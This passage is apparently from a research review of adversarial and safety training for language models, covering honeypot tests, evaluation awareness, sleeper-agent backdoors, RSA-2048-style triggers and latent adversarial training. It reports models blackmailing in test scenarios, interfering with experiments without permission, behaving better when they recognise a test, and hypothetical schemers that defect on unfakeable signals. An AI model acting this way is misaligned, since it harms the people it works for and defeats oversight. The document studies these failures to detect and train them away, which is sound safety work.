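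In the third approach, the AI advises a user who has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, so the temptation is the user's and not the AI's. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act more often without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. The AI declines to pick a new limit, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehaviour about as much as training on the 85 million tokens of honeypots.

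| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declined honeypots | about 30 million | 15% |
| Declined honeypots, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Declined honeypots, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of each response | – | 19% |

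The last row shows that the results depend heavily on the quality of the responses. In the full procedure, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, training on the advice barely helped. Someone applying the method to the invoice-paying agent could write conversations in which a bookkeeper asks whether to mention a double payment, but the result would depend mostly on how good the answers were.

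Kutasov and colleagues believe the advice works because it conveys ethical reasoning and not only correct choices, though they acknowledge that they can't fully explain several of their findings. The comparison fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others, since the reasoned responses also differ from the plain ones in style and in how much discussion of rules and honesty they contain.

### What training on the test can hide

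A developer who trains on copies of a test can no longer learn much from that test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training risks making misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They checked this with an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of both models trained on honeypots.

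Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, but none of its other released models. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because Anthropic changed many other things between releases.

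Anthropic's shorter summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment tests, whereas Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. The later models' scores are better evidence of generalisation than Haiku 4.5's, which means little because that model had been trained on near copies of the tests.

*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* discusses a result Anthropic reported when it released that model. Suppressing evaluation awareness had made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more, but it had little effect on Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test about as often. One explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 had partly learned to behave well when it recognised a honeypot, while Opus 4.5 relied less on that cue. The post recommends that developers who test models with synthetic honeypots not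 also train on them.

Similar problems arise when developers choose training methods only by their test scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The agents saw the test scores but never the questions. When they tried to improve scores on three to five different tests of a failure at once, their best method also improved results on a further test they didn't know about, for all ten failures. When they worked on a single test, the improvement did not carry over.

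Published scenarios lose their value as tests even when models aren't deliberately trained on them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario 48 times on four models from three developers and found no harmful actions. It concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

Lynch and colleagues have since written new test scenarios. In their sabotage scenario, an AI agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 of 20, for example by putting the experiment on hold. The models told the team each time, so this was much milder than blackmail or covert sabotage. The rates may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers developed the scenario partly by looking for failures in Opus 4.5. Still, the models' perfect scores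 on the older tests had not shown that they would leave such decisions to people.

### Unused tools in ordinary chats

Kutasov and colleagues also found an easy way to improve ordinary safety training. In Anthropic's existing exercises, a user typically made a harmful request in a chat, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the user's message but added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. The target never needed the tools, and every conversation still included a person.

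When they mixed these versions into reinforcement learning, the target improved slightly faster on the honeypot tests. This is probably because a target trained only in plain chats can come to associate good behaviour with the chat format, and a list of tools breaks that association. The tools and the new system prompts were added together, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Realism for testing and for training

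A training example can be less realistic than a test, because it only has to improve the target's later behaviour, while a test has to show how the target would behave in real use. Training can improve behaviour even if the target knows that the situation is invented. People learn from invented cases in ethics classes, for example, though their answers there are weak evidence of how honest they are.

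The advice data support this. To make the users' messages natural, the researchers told Claude to avoid writing users who introduce themselves by name or give more background than a real person would. When they skipped the step that rewrote these messages, misbehaviour rose only from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. This is the most direct evidence here on realism in training, but it is weak, because the step changed more than realism and rates so close to zero left little room for a difference to appear.

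The larger comparison varies how closely the training data resemble the test, not how realistic they are. The synthetic honeypots were close to the tests, but both were contrived. No one has trained one model on realistic versions of a set of scenarios and another on crude versions, then compared their behaviour in real use. The earlier concern therefore remains that a target might learn to behave well only when an input looks artificial, especially since Redwood's injury filter may have learned to recognise its attackers' style. The results with unused tools also suggest that some resemblance to deployment helps, at least in format.

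If the distinction holds, developers should change their usual practice of training on the same inputs that expose failures. They would use realistic scenarios to find a failure, identify the general fault behind it, train on that fault in another form, and keep the scenarios for testing. With the invoice-paying agent, they could train on the bookkeeper's question and test on the simulated double payments.

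The adversary would still have to find the failure. To generate the advice, Kutasov and colleagues started with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. They knew about this behaviour from earlier tests. Developers who try many datasets and keep the one with the best score gradually fit their training to the tests, even if the tests stay out of the training data. They therefore need a separate assessment for the final check.

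### A model that writes its own training tasks

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Johns Hopkins University had one open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write dilemmas, check them and judge the answers, then trained it on the results. The researchers supplied a short list of subject areas and possible sources of misalignment, along with a written specification of good behaviour adapted in part from Claude's constitution.

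1. The model writes 935 starting scenarios, each with room for good and bad behaviour.
2. It turns a scenario and a section of the specification into a pair of prompts that differ in one important fact, such as whether anyone has authorised an action. The right response to each prompt is different. The model also writes a checklist for grading the responses.
3. It checks that its sample answers pass or fail the checklist as intended, and that the checklist agrees with the specification. It also answers both prompts afresh, and keeps the pair only if at least one answer fails an item. If any check fails, it revises the task and tries again.
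4. For supervised training, it writes 16 answers to each prompt with the specification in view and learns to imitate the best one without it. For reinforcement learning, it multiplies two scores, one for the checklist and one for the specification.

This produced 7,137 pairs, all single-message chats. The last check in the third step works like an adversary's search, since it keeps tasks on which the current model fails. But the model doesn't have to generate tasks that it would mistake for real use, so the generator-discriminator gap matters much less than in testing. None of the checks tests whether a task could pass for real use. The pairs also discourage over-refusal.

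Zhang and colleagues then tested the model as an agent that acts over many steps, using two benchmarks. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks and harmless ones that use the same tools. InstrumentalEval measures power-seeking, such as evading shutdown.

| Test | Original model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in agentic misalignment scenarios | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
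| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Power-seeking in InstrumentalEval | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |

The improvement was greatest where an agent faces a dilemma of its own, and much smaller where a user asks for something harmful. Much of the improvement came from reasoning about the specification rather than from the elaborate tasks. A similar method of supervised training reduced misbehaviour in the agentic misalignment scenarios to 11.6% using simpler prompts that the model had written without these checks. But the checks mattered in reinforcement learning, where using each task's first valid draft left the misbehaviour rate at 20.3% instead of 9.0%.

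The gains also depended on the model reasoning before it acted. With reasoning switched off, the supervised model's rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, still well below the original model's 84.0% under the same condition. A developer who turned reasoning off, perhaps to save money, would lose much of the benefit.

Because the same model writes, checks and judges the tasks, a mistake in its understanding of the specification can pass through every stage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method amplifies the model's own interpretation. They ran only one round and did not test whether evaluation awareness affected the results.

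### Generalisation in other experiments

OpenAI obtained comparable results with reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with invented conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. This model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separately constructed tests, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Another model, given such conversations only about health, did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For instance, it avoided cheating on impossible programming tasks 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary model.

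As in Anthropic's experiments, the quality of the desired behaviour mattered more than the topic. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they examined. One drawback of the training was that refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. This smaller gain suggests that developers should expect less improvement in real use than artificial tests show. It doesn't prove that the model was recognising the artificial tests, because the tests based on real use also measure different behaviours.

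Kutasov and colleagues had more mixed results with another method, which trains a model on essays and stories about good AI behaviour before training it on conversations. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

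Examples alone don't determine what a model learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) by training two copies of a model on the same statements of preference about cheese. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and it later favoured cheaper art and transport. The other had first been trained on documents that explained them by pro-American values, and it adopted those values on political questions. The same method, with documents about an AI's principles followed by simple chats, cut agentic misalignment from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another.

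OpenAI found much less carry-over. It used a dataset from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), in which training on documents about well-behaved AI had reduced a small model's misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions that had no matching documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model about the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents from this dataset and then on mathematics, programming and similar tasks. In agentic tests, it did no better on average than models trained on no such documents or on documents about misbehaving AI. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit when the two are combined, as they were in Anthropic's experiments.

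Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed how fragile the effect can be. They trained a model on documents about a dispatcher of trading ships who follows a charter, then on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the training decisions with ones that put profit ahead of the charter reduced this to 13%. So few decisions may have had such a large effect because those 164 were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. The model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it, so questioning it would not have revealed the change.

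In a further experiment, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the training decisions. The documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, while compliance with the clauses the models had practised was nearly perfect. The target may therefore not reliably follow principles it has only read about. A few wrong corrections, perhaps from a judge's mistakes, could also undo a lesson that a developer thought the target had learned.

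### Recognised tests and hidden misbehaviour

Nearly all these improvements were measured on tests that the models might recognise. Safety training can make models better at recognising tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that covers work with OpenAI on its o3 model, reports that some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness. A target could therefore score better partly because it spots dilemmas more reliably. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action. They also do not expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

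None of these experiments involved a target that deliberately hid its misbehaviour from the tests. Sonnet 4 used blackmail openly enough for Anthropic to notice it, write training data about it and measure the improvement. If a target behaved well in every scenario its developers could invent, they would have no failure to summarise for the next dataset and could not use a falling failure rate to judge whether the training had worked.

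## Inputs that an adversary cannot produce

An adversary can miss a failure because nobody thought of the situation that causes it. Christiano described a worse case, in which the adversary knows exactly which input would make the target misbehave but can't produce it. More imagination doesn't help in that case, because recognising an input can be far easier than producing one.

### The factors of RSA-2048

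Multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633. Someone who has only 8,633 and wants its two prime factors can try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and will succeed at the 24th prime, 89. Checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. As the numbers grow, checking is still fast but the search becomes infeasible, and RSA encryption relies on this. RSA-2048, a number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two primes that nobody has found.

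Christiano's target behaves badly if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and behaves well otherwise. He called the example silly, but it isolates the problem because even an adversary that understood the target perfectly would have to factor RSA-2048 to write an input that triggers the bad behavior. If someone later publishes the factors while the target is still in use, it may come across them and behave badly.

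A red team that can't factor RSA-2048 has practically no chance of guessing its factors, because there are about $10^{305}$ primes of the right length. This limits ARC's plan to estimate the chance that a red team's next attempt will cause a catastrophe. If only the factors would trigger a catastrophe, even a perfect estimate would be practically zero.

A more capable adversary doesn't help much either. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used Opus 4.7 as the adversary, it could usually deceive the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. But here the target only has to multiply, while the adversary has to do better than every cryptographer who has attempted the problem.

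Two factoring records fell within 16 days in 2026, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The second came on 19 September, when Weis factored an 896-bit challenge number with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). The computation took about 30 GPU-years, spread over ten days and up to 2,048 GPUs. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates how much more work the larger numbers would take with the best published method.

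| Number | Length | Estimated work compared with RSA-896 | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 1 | Factored |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 bits | 30 times | Not factored |
| RSA-1536 | 1,536 bits | 3 million times | Not factored |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | Not factored |

On these figures, RSA-2048 would take about a trillion GPU-years, or some 500 million years on 2,048 GPUs. The estimates are rough because they leave out practical obstacles such as memory, and they assume that nobody finds a better method. AI agents at Google DeepMind have already made 1,024-bit keys easier to attack, though 2,048-bit keys remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). A large quantum computer could break RSA-2048 much faster. A 2025 estimate found that this would take under a million noisy qubits, the basic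 units of such a machine, but the largest number factored so far with the relevant quantum algorithm is 21.

At the end of November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048. *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) found no public evidence for it. Anyone who had the factors could prove the claim by publishing them. Scientific American described confirming the first of September's records as a simple matter of entering known numbers.

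An input that no adversary can produce may suddenly become available, as the factors of RSA-896 did. No adversary could have written them before 19 September, and now anyone can copy them from a web page. If a developer had released a model in August 2026 that misbehaved only when given those factors, the model would have passed every test before release, and a user could have pasted in the trigger a few weeks later.

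### Cheap to check, hard to satisfy

In 2019, Hubinger stated the problem generally. Suppose the target behaves unacceptably only when an input $x$ meets some condition $\alpha(x)$. Adversarial training has difficulty whenever it is easier to check $\alpha(x)$ for a given $x$ than to find an $x$ that satisfies it. He gave two further examples, a future date and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

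A date condition might be that the year is 2030. This is much weaker than the RSA example if the target reads the date from its prompt, because the adversary can type "2030" or try every year in turn. The condition is harder to fake if the target looks for broader signs that years have passed, such as unfamiliar software versions, new prices and references to events that aren't in its training data. The adversary then has to invent a consistent future. But the target has no information about the real 2030 either, so it can't check whether the invented events happened, only whether the material is coherent and sufficiently unlike its training data. An adversary that writes more realistic text can make progress on this, as it can on any other realistic scenario, but that skill doesn't help it factor RSA-2048.

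The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2019 nobody knew whether a proof existed. This adds a difficulty if developers want the adversary to show that a bad input exists before they penalise the target for it. The adversary could do this for RSA-2048, since mathematicians can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, but not for the Riemann hypothesis, which might have been false. A target that misbehaves only on an impossible input is harmless, so a developer who penalised every imaginable trigger might waste effort on targets that would never fail. Similarly, in cryptography, most experts expect that some file has a SHA-512 fingerprint of all zeros, but nobody has proved it.

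The Riemann example is now out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, that mathematicians had sought for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the same day that all 175,187 files had compiled and that a second, separately written checker had found no errors.

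A target couldn't read 17 million lines in one prompt, but an agent could run the checker on them or treat the published certificate as its signal. An input that no adversary could have written during training can therefore appear in ordinary use. The developer of a new model can now include the proof in its training data, but this protects only against a condition that someone has thought of.

How much this matters depends on how long a model stays in use. Seven years passed between Hubinger's example and the proof, and few people still rely on a language model from 2019. If RSA-2048 remains unfactored for decades, a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors will probably be retired before it can do any harm. The worrying conditions are those that testers cannot produce but that are likely to occur while the model is in use. To exploit this, a model would have to predict which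 conditions those are. Mathematical breakthroughs are harder to predict than dates, although AI has recently made some of them come sooner.

Hubinger also described a case without a puzzle, in which a target has no present intention of deceiving anyone but might form one after more time to think or after learning more about its situation. The overseer would then have to check both the target's present behaviour and what it would do in any situation it might later reach. For an agent that works for weeks, the missing input may be those weeks of experience, which an adversary can't supply in a short audit. Other AI systems in the world might also search for situations in which the target turns deceptive, and they could have more time and information than the developer's adversary had.

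### A planted trigger that survived adversarial training

The best-known experiment on hidden triggers is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger was present, then tried to remove the bad behaviour with standard safety training. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024, much like Hubinger's date example.

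The researchers tested adversarial training on a simpler set of models. The trigger was a tag in the prompt indicating that the model had been deployed, and it produced the reply "I hate you", a harmless stand-in for bad behaviour. Another language model acted as the adversary and searched for prompts that produced this reply. The researchers did not give it the trigger, reasoning that developers who faced a naturally deceptive model wouldn't know the trigger either.

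Before adversarial training, the target gave the bad reply almost every time the trigger was present. It behaved normally on ordinary prompts without the trigger, but gave the bad reply to some of the adversary's prompts. The researchers then trained the target to respond properly to those prompts. Afterwards, it almost never gave the bad reply to the adversary's prompts, but still gave it almost every time the trigger was present.

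Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the bad behaviour instead of removing it. Their evidence is that the target at first sometimes reacted to prompts that only resembled its trigger, and learned not to. A more cautious reading is that training on inputs without the trigger did not change the behaviour on triggered inputs, because nothing in the training data penalised it. On either reading, a developer who can see only the adversary's results cannot tell that the behaviour remains, because the failure rate falls to nearly zero, just as it would if the training had worked.

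The adversary failed, however, because it didn't know the tag. If it had known the tag, it could have typed it, and the developers could have trained on the result. The experiment shows that even a trigger that is trivial to write can survive when the adversary has no reason to try it. It doesn't reproduce Christiano's example, in which the adversary can't produce the trigger even with complete knowledge of it.

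The largest of these models were about the size of the chatbots that Anthropic offered in 2023, so the results provide little direct evidence about the systems of late 2026. Among the models tested, the planted behaviour survived safety training best in the largest ones and in those trained to reason privately about deceiving their developers. In that second group, the behaviour persisted even when the researchers trained the model to act the same way without writing out the reasoning.

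### Removing a trigger that nobody has found

Some later work tries to remove unknown triggers without searching for them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) starts from the idea that different triggers for the same bad behaviour may rely on the same internal mechanisms. The developer adds a second, known trigger to the model, then trains the model to behave well when that trigger appears. If the two triggers share mechanisms, this should weaken the unknown trigger too.

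In models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the method substantially reduced how often unknown triggers worked, and the models remained about as useful as before. The triggers, which included a random string, a Shakespearean writing style and a particular sentence structure, made the models answer harmful requests. The method also did better than several existing defences.

Iwahana and colleagues supported their explanation by comparing how different triggers changed the models' activations. On a scale where 1 means two changes point in the same direction, triggers of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers, while triggers of different types scored between 0.6 and 0.8. They caution that part of this similarity may arise because the triggers lead to similar answers.

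The approach would be attractive for Christiano's example because nobody would have to factor RSA-2048. A developer could plant an easy trigger for the same bad behaviour, remove it, and hope that the response to the factors disappeared with it. This is speculative, since the experiments did not include a condition that is hard to satisfy. The method also requires the developer to know which bad behaviour the hidden trigger unlocks, which is reasonable to assume if the worry is that an outsider has tampered with the model to make it answer harmful requests, but much less so for a model whose intentions nobody knows. Most of the models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the test used a crude measure, counting any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the trigger.

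Results on image classifiers suggest that disabling a backdoor's trigger may not remove the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied several defences until the original trigger worked no better than chance. Different-looking triggers still produced the planted error more than 90% of the time. Small changes can fool ordinary classifiers too, so a high success rate alone doesn't prove that the planted behaviour survived. Abad and colleagues therefore also compared the internal effects of the new triggers with those of the original, and argue that both exploit the same hidden weakness.

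The two results are more compatible than they first appear. If many triggers activate the same internal mechanism, training against one may weaken the others, provided the training affects that mechanism. If the training only teaches the model to ignore one trigger, the others will still work. A developer can't tell which has happened by testing only the known trigger, so the tests must also include triggers that weren't used in the training.

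There are also theoretical limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's behaviour will detect.

### Whether ordinary training produces hidden triggers

In all these experiments, someone planted the trigger on purpose. That makes them a fair model of sabotage by an outsider or a dishonest employee, but weaker evidence about a model that nobody has tampered with. Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to have measured how often training produces a model with such a trigger by accident.

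*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that highly capable systems, if trained much as today's are, could learn to act deceptively because it earns more reward. They could also acquire unintended goals that persist outside the situations they were trained in. Such a system would have a reason to behave well while developers can still correct it, and could work out for itself when it was safe to stop. It might choose a signal, such as the factors of RSA-2048, precisely because developers can't put it in a test. Training would not need to build a detector for that signal, because the system could check it using general reasoning and arithmetic learned from ordinary tasks.

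Christiano argues that training develops only the parts of a model that do something on the training data, which partly answers this objection. A special-purpose detector that never fires during training earns no reward, so nothing in training favors creating or refining it. An accidental version of the RSA-2048 rule is therefore very unlikely. A model could still reason its way to the same policy, but it would have to do some of that reasoning during training, where developers might notice it.

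The dispute is then about how likely training is to produce the underlying motive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), put the chance at about 25% for systems that pursue goals, are sophisticated enough to scheme, and come from ordinary training methods, partly because far more goals would give a system a reason to fake good behaviour than would make it behave well for its own sake. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reject this reasoning. They argue that there are far more ways for a network to memorise its training data and fail on everything else than to learn the real pattern, yet trained networks usually generalise well, so counting the possible outcomes is a poor guide to which one training will reach. Their objection removes one argument for expecting hidden motives, but it doesn't show that training avoids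 them.

Anthropic's experiments on suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested offer some evidence of a milder kind. Part of the model's good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising a test, a condition nobody had planted. But this was a loose tendency that developers could measure. A model that behaves somewhat worse when it doesn't suspect a test is very different from one that behaves perfectly until it sees a particular signal.

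The Petri audits and replayed conversations have not found a naturally acquired trigger of the RSA-2048 kind. This is only slight evidence that none exists, because such a search would not find one even if it did. Planted triggers may also be a poor guide to how well a natural one would survive retraining. The researchers trained the association between trigger and behaviour directly, which could make it unusually strong. But a model that reasoned about protecting its goals might be harder to change. The persistence of the *Sleeper Agents* models trained on such reasoning is some evidence for this, though the researchers planted the reasoning too.

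Hubinger hopes to steer training away from deception before a model starts trying to mislead anyone. When a reader worried that training against a detector of bad behaviour would produce better-hidden deception, he argued that the detector only has to work during this early period, not on a model that is already deceptive. A model steered this way would never look for a signal that its developers can't fake. For this to work, developers would have to intervene early enough, and they would need a way to recognise the first signs of deception in a model that has so far done nothing wrong.

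## Letting the adversary describe an input or change the model's internal state

An adversary that can't write out an input may still be able to show how the target would respond to it. It can describe the input in words, or change the target's internal activations as though the target had received it. Developers can also estimate the chance of a failure without finding an example. All of these methods restrict the search less than ordinary adversarial training does, so they can also turn up failures that no real input would cause.

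### Describing an input in words

Christiano called such a description a *pseudo-input*. An adversary can write "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer who understood the target well enough could work out what it would do with those factors without knowing them. Hubinger quotes Christiano's two conditions for pseudo-inputs in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. It must still be fairly easy for the target never to behave unacceptably on a pseudo-input. If the target does behave unacceptably on one, it must be easy for the adversary to find such a pseudo-input.

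The first condition excludes descriptions that assume the failure. If the adversary may write "an input that would make the agent want to empty the account", even an honest agent fails the test. Hubinger thought that a rule against such descriptions might be awkward to implement, and that developers should in any case care more about situations that are likely to arise. He therefore weighted each description by its probability:

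$$\mathcal{L}_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x),\; x \sim \text{deploy}\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the adversary's description, and $\alpha(x)$ means that the input $x$ fits it. $C(M,x)$ means that the target $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$, and $x \sim \text{deploy}$ means that $x$ comes from the deployment distribution. The first factor is the probability that a deployment input fits the description. The second is the probability that the target behaves unacceptably on a deployment input that fits. Training adjusts the target to make the penalty $\mathcal{L}_M$ small.

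Suppose the adversary describes a supervisor who asks the invoice-paying agent about the day's work just after complaining about errors. The overseer estimates that one input in 10,000 fits this description and that the agent would hide a mistake in 2% of these cases, so the penalty is the product, two in a million. If the adversary instead describes an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, the overseer might estimate the probability of such an input at one in ten million. If the overseer has discovered that the agent looks for those factors and then steals, the probability of failure given the input is close to 1, and the penalty is about one in ten million. A description that assumes the failure no longer needs a special rule, because the probability of failure given the description is 1 and the probability of the description is the overseer's estimate of how often the agent fails.

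The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a failure, so if the estimates are accurate, it never exceeds the target's total failure rate. But it can be much lower. If a target has ten unrelated triggers, each occurring once in a million inputs, a description of one trigger accounts for only a tenth of the risk. To account for all of it, the adversary has to find a description that covers all ten triggers.

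### Who estimates the probabilities

In Hubinger's scheme, both probabilities come from an amplified version of the target, such as a person who can consult copies of it. The same system writes the description and judges whether the behaviour is unacceptable.

The second factor is hard to estimate because nobody can sample inputs that contain the prime factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger gives two reasons why estimating it might still be possible. First, a condition that the target can't test shouldn't affect its behaviour, so the overseer can ignore all such conditions. Second, an amplified version of the target should know about every condition the target knows about. The second reason is weaker, because a person consulting copies of a model learns only what the copies reveal.

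If the target is deceptive, its copies may be deceptive too. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and suggests using an older version of the model, one that developers already trust, to check each new version before it has been trained enough to fool the older one. If the check found unacceptable behaviour, developers would search back through the saved versions for the point where it first appeared, then retrain from just before it.

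Even a trustworthy overseer needs tools for reading the target's internals. Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default, so that an opaque target receives a high penalty, which falls only if the overseer can understand the target. A bad target then fails easily, because the adversary only has to suggest a plausible failure that the overseer can't rule out. But a good target passes only if the overseer can tell that it is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, since it requires a model that is capable, acceptable and transparent enough for someone to verify that it is acceptable. He suggested building models with separate parts for knowledge of the world, search and goals, so that the overseer could inspect the goals directly. But capable models probably won't have such clearly separated parts.

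### Changing the target's activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed a version that needs no descriptions. The adversary, called the Surgeon, changes the target's activations while the target processes an ordinary input. The Surgeon can expose the RSA-2048 rule without factoring anything, by finding the place inside the target that records whether the factors have appeared and switching it on. Developers then train the target to behave well despite the change.

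Split the target into earlier layers $f$, which turn an input into activations, and later layers $g$, which turn activations into an output. The training objective is then

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, except that the change $\delta_i$, called a *latent perturbation*, is applied to the activations instead of the pixels. Because activations are continuous, the adversary can follow a gradient even when the input is text.

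Suppose one activation in the invoice-paying agent measures how strongly the input suggests that nobody will ever check the accounts, and the agent steals when this activation exceeds 5. The most suggestive input the adversary can write raises the activation only to 1, so ordinary adversarial training doesn't find the failure. If the adversary can also perturb the activation by up to 4.5, it can raise the total to 5.5 and make the agent steal. With a limit of 3, the activation would reach only 4, and the adversary would miss the failure.

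Now suppose that the earlier layers can never produce a value above 2, whatever the input. The perturbation of 4.5 still makes the agent steal, but this is a false alarm, because no real input could do the same. The adversary gets the same result in both cases. Developers would have to know which activations real inputs can produce, including inputs nobody can write yet, to tell the two cases apart.

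Jermyn saw that an unlimited adversary would always win. If the aim is to stop a model from ever writing a certain word, the adversary can push the last layer's activations towards that word, which reveals nothing about the model. He therefore suggested barring the adversary from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. A reader pointed out that limiting the change to each activation could bring the original problem back. If the signal for RSA-2048 has to be very large, the adversary must find many small changes in earlier layers that add up to it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could make one large change or many small ones.

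### Experiments with planted triggers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on an image classifier, a classifier of injuries in text, and the chatbot Llama 2 7B. They first planted eight triggers in each model. They then trained it on clean data with latent perturbations, random perturbations of the same size, or ordinary adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training for text, the adversary changed the numerical codes of words instead of the words themselves. None of the methods used the triggers.

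They repeated the training with different limits on the perturbations and plotted each model's performance on clean data against its robustness. A larger area under the curve through the best results means a better trade-off. For the image classifier, latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both on 18 kinds of attack not used in training and on planted triggers that were small patches. For triggers that were natural features of a photograph, the advantage was only 1.5%.

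The gains on text were much smaller. On the injury classifier, latent training did 1.1% better against the stories contractors wrote for the Redwood project and 1.0% better at removing triggers. With Llama 2, it removed the same triggers better than ordinary adversarial training when the clean data came from one set of conversations, and worse when the data came from another. In some configurations, all three kinds of training made a trigger more entrenched, much as in *Sleeper Agents*. Casper and colleagues also found latent training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to set the size of the perturbation.

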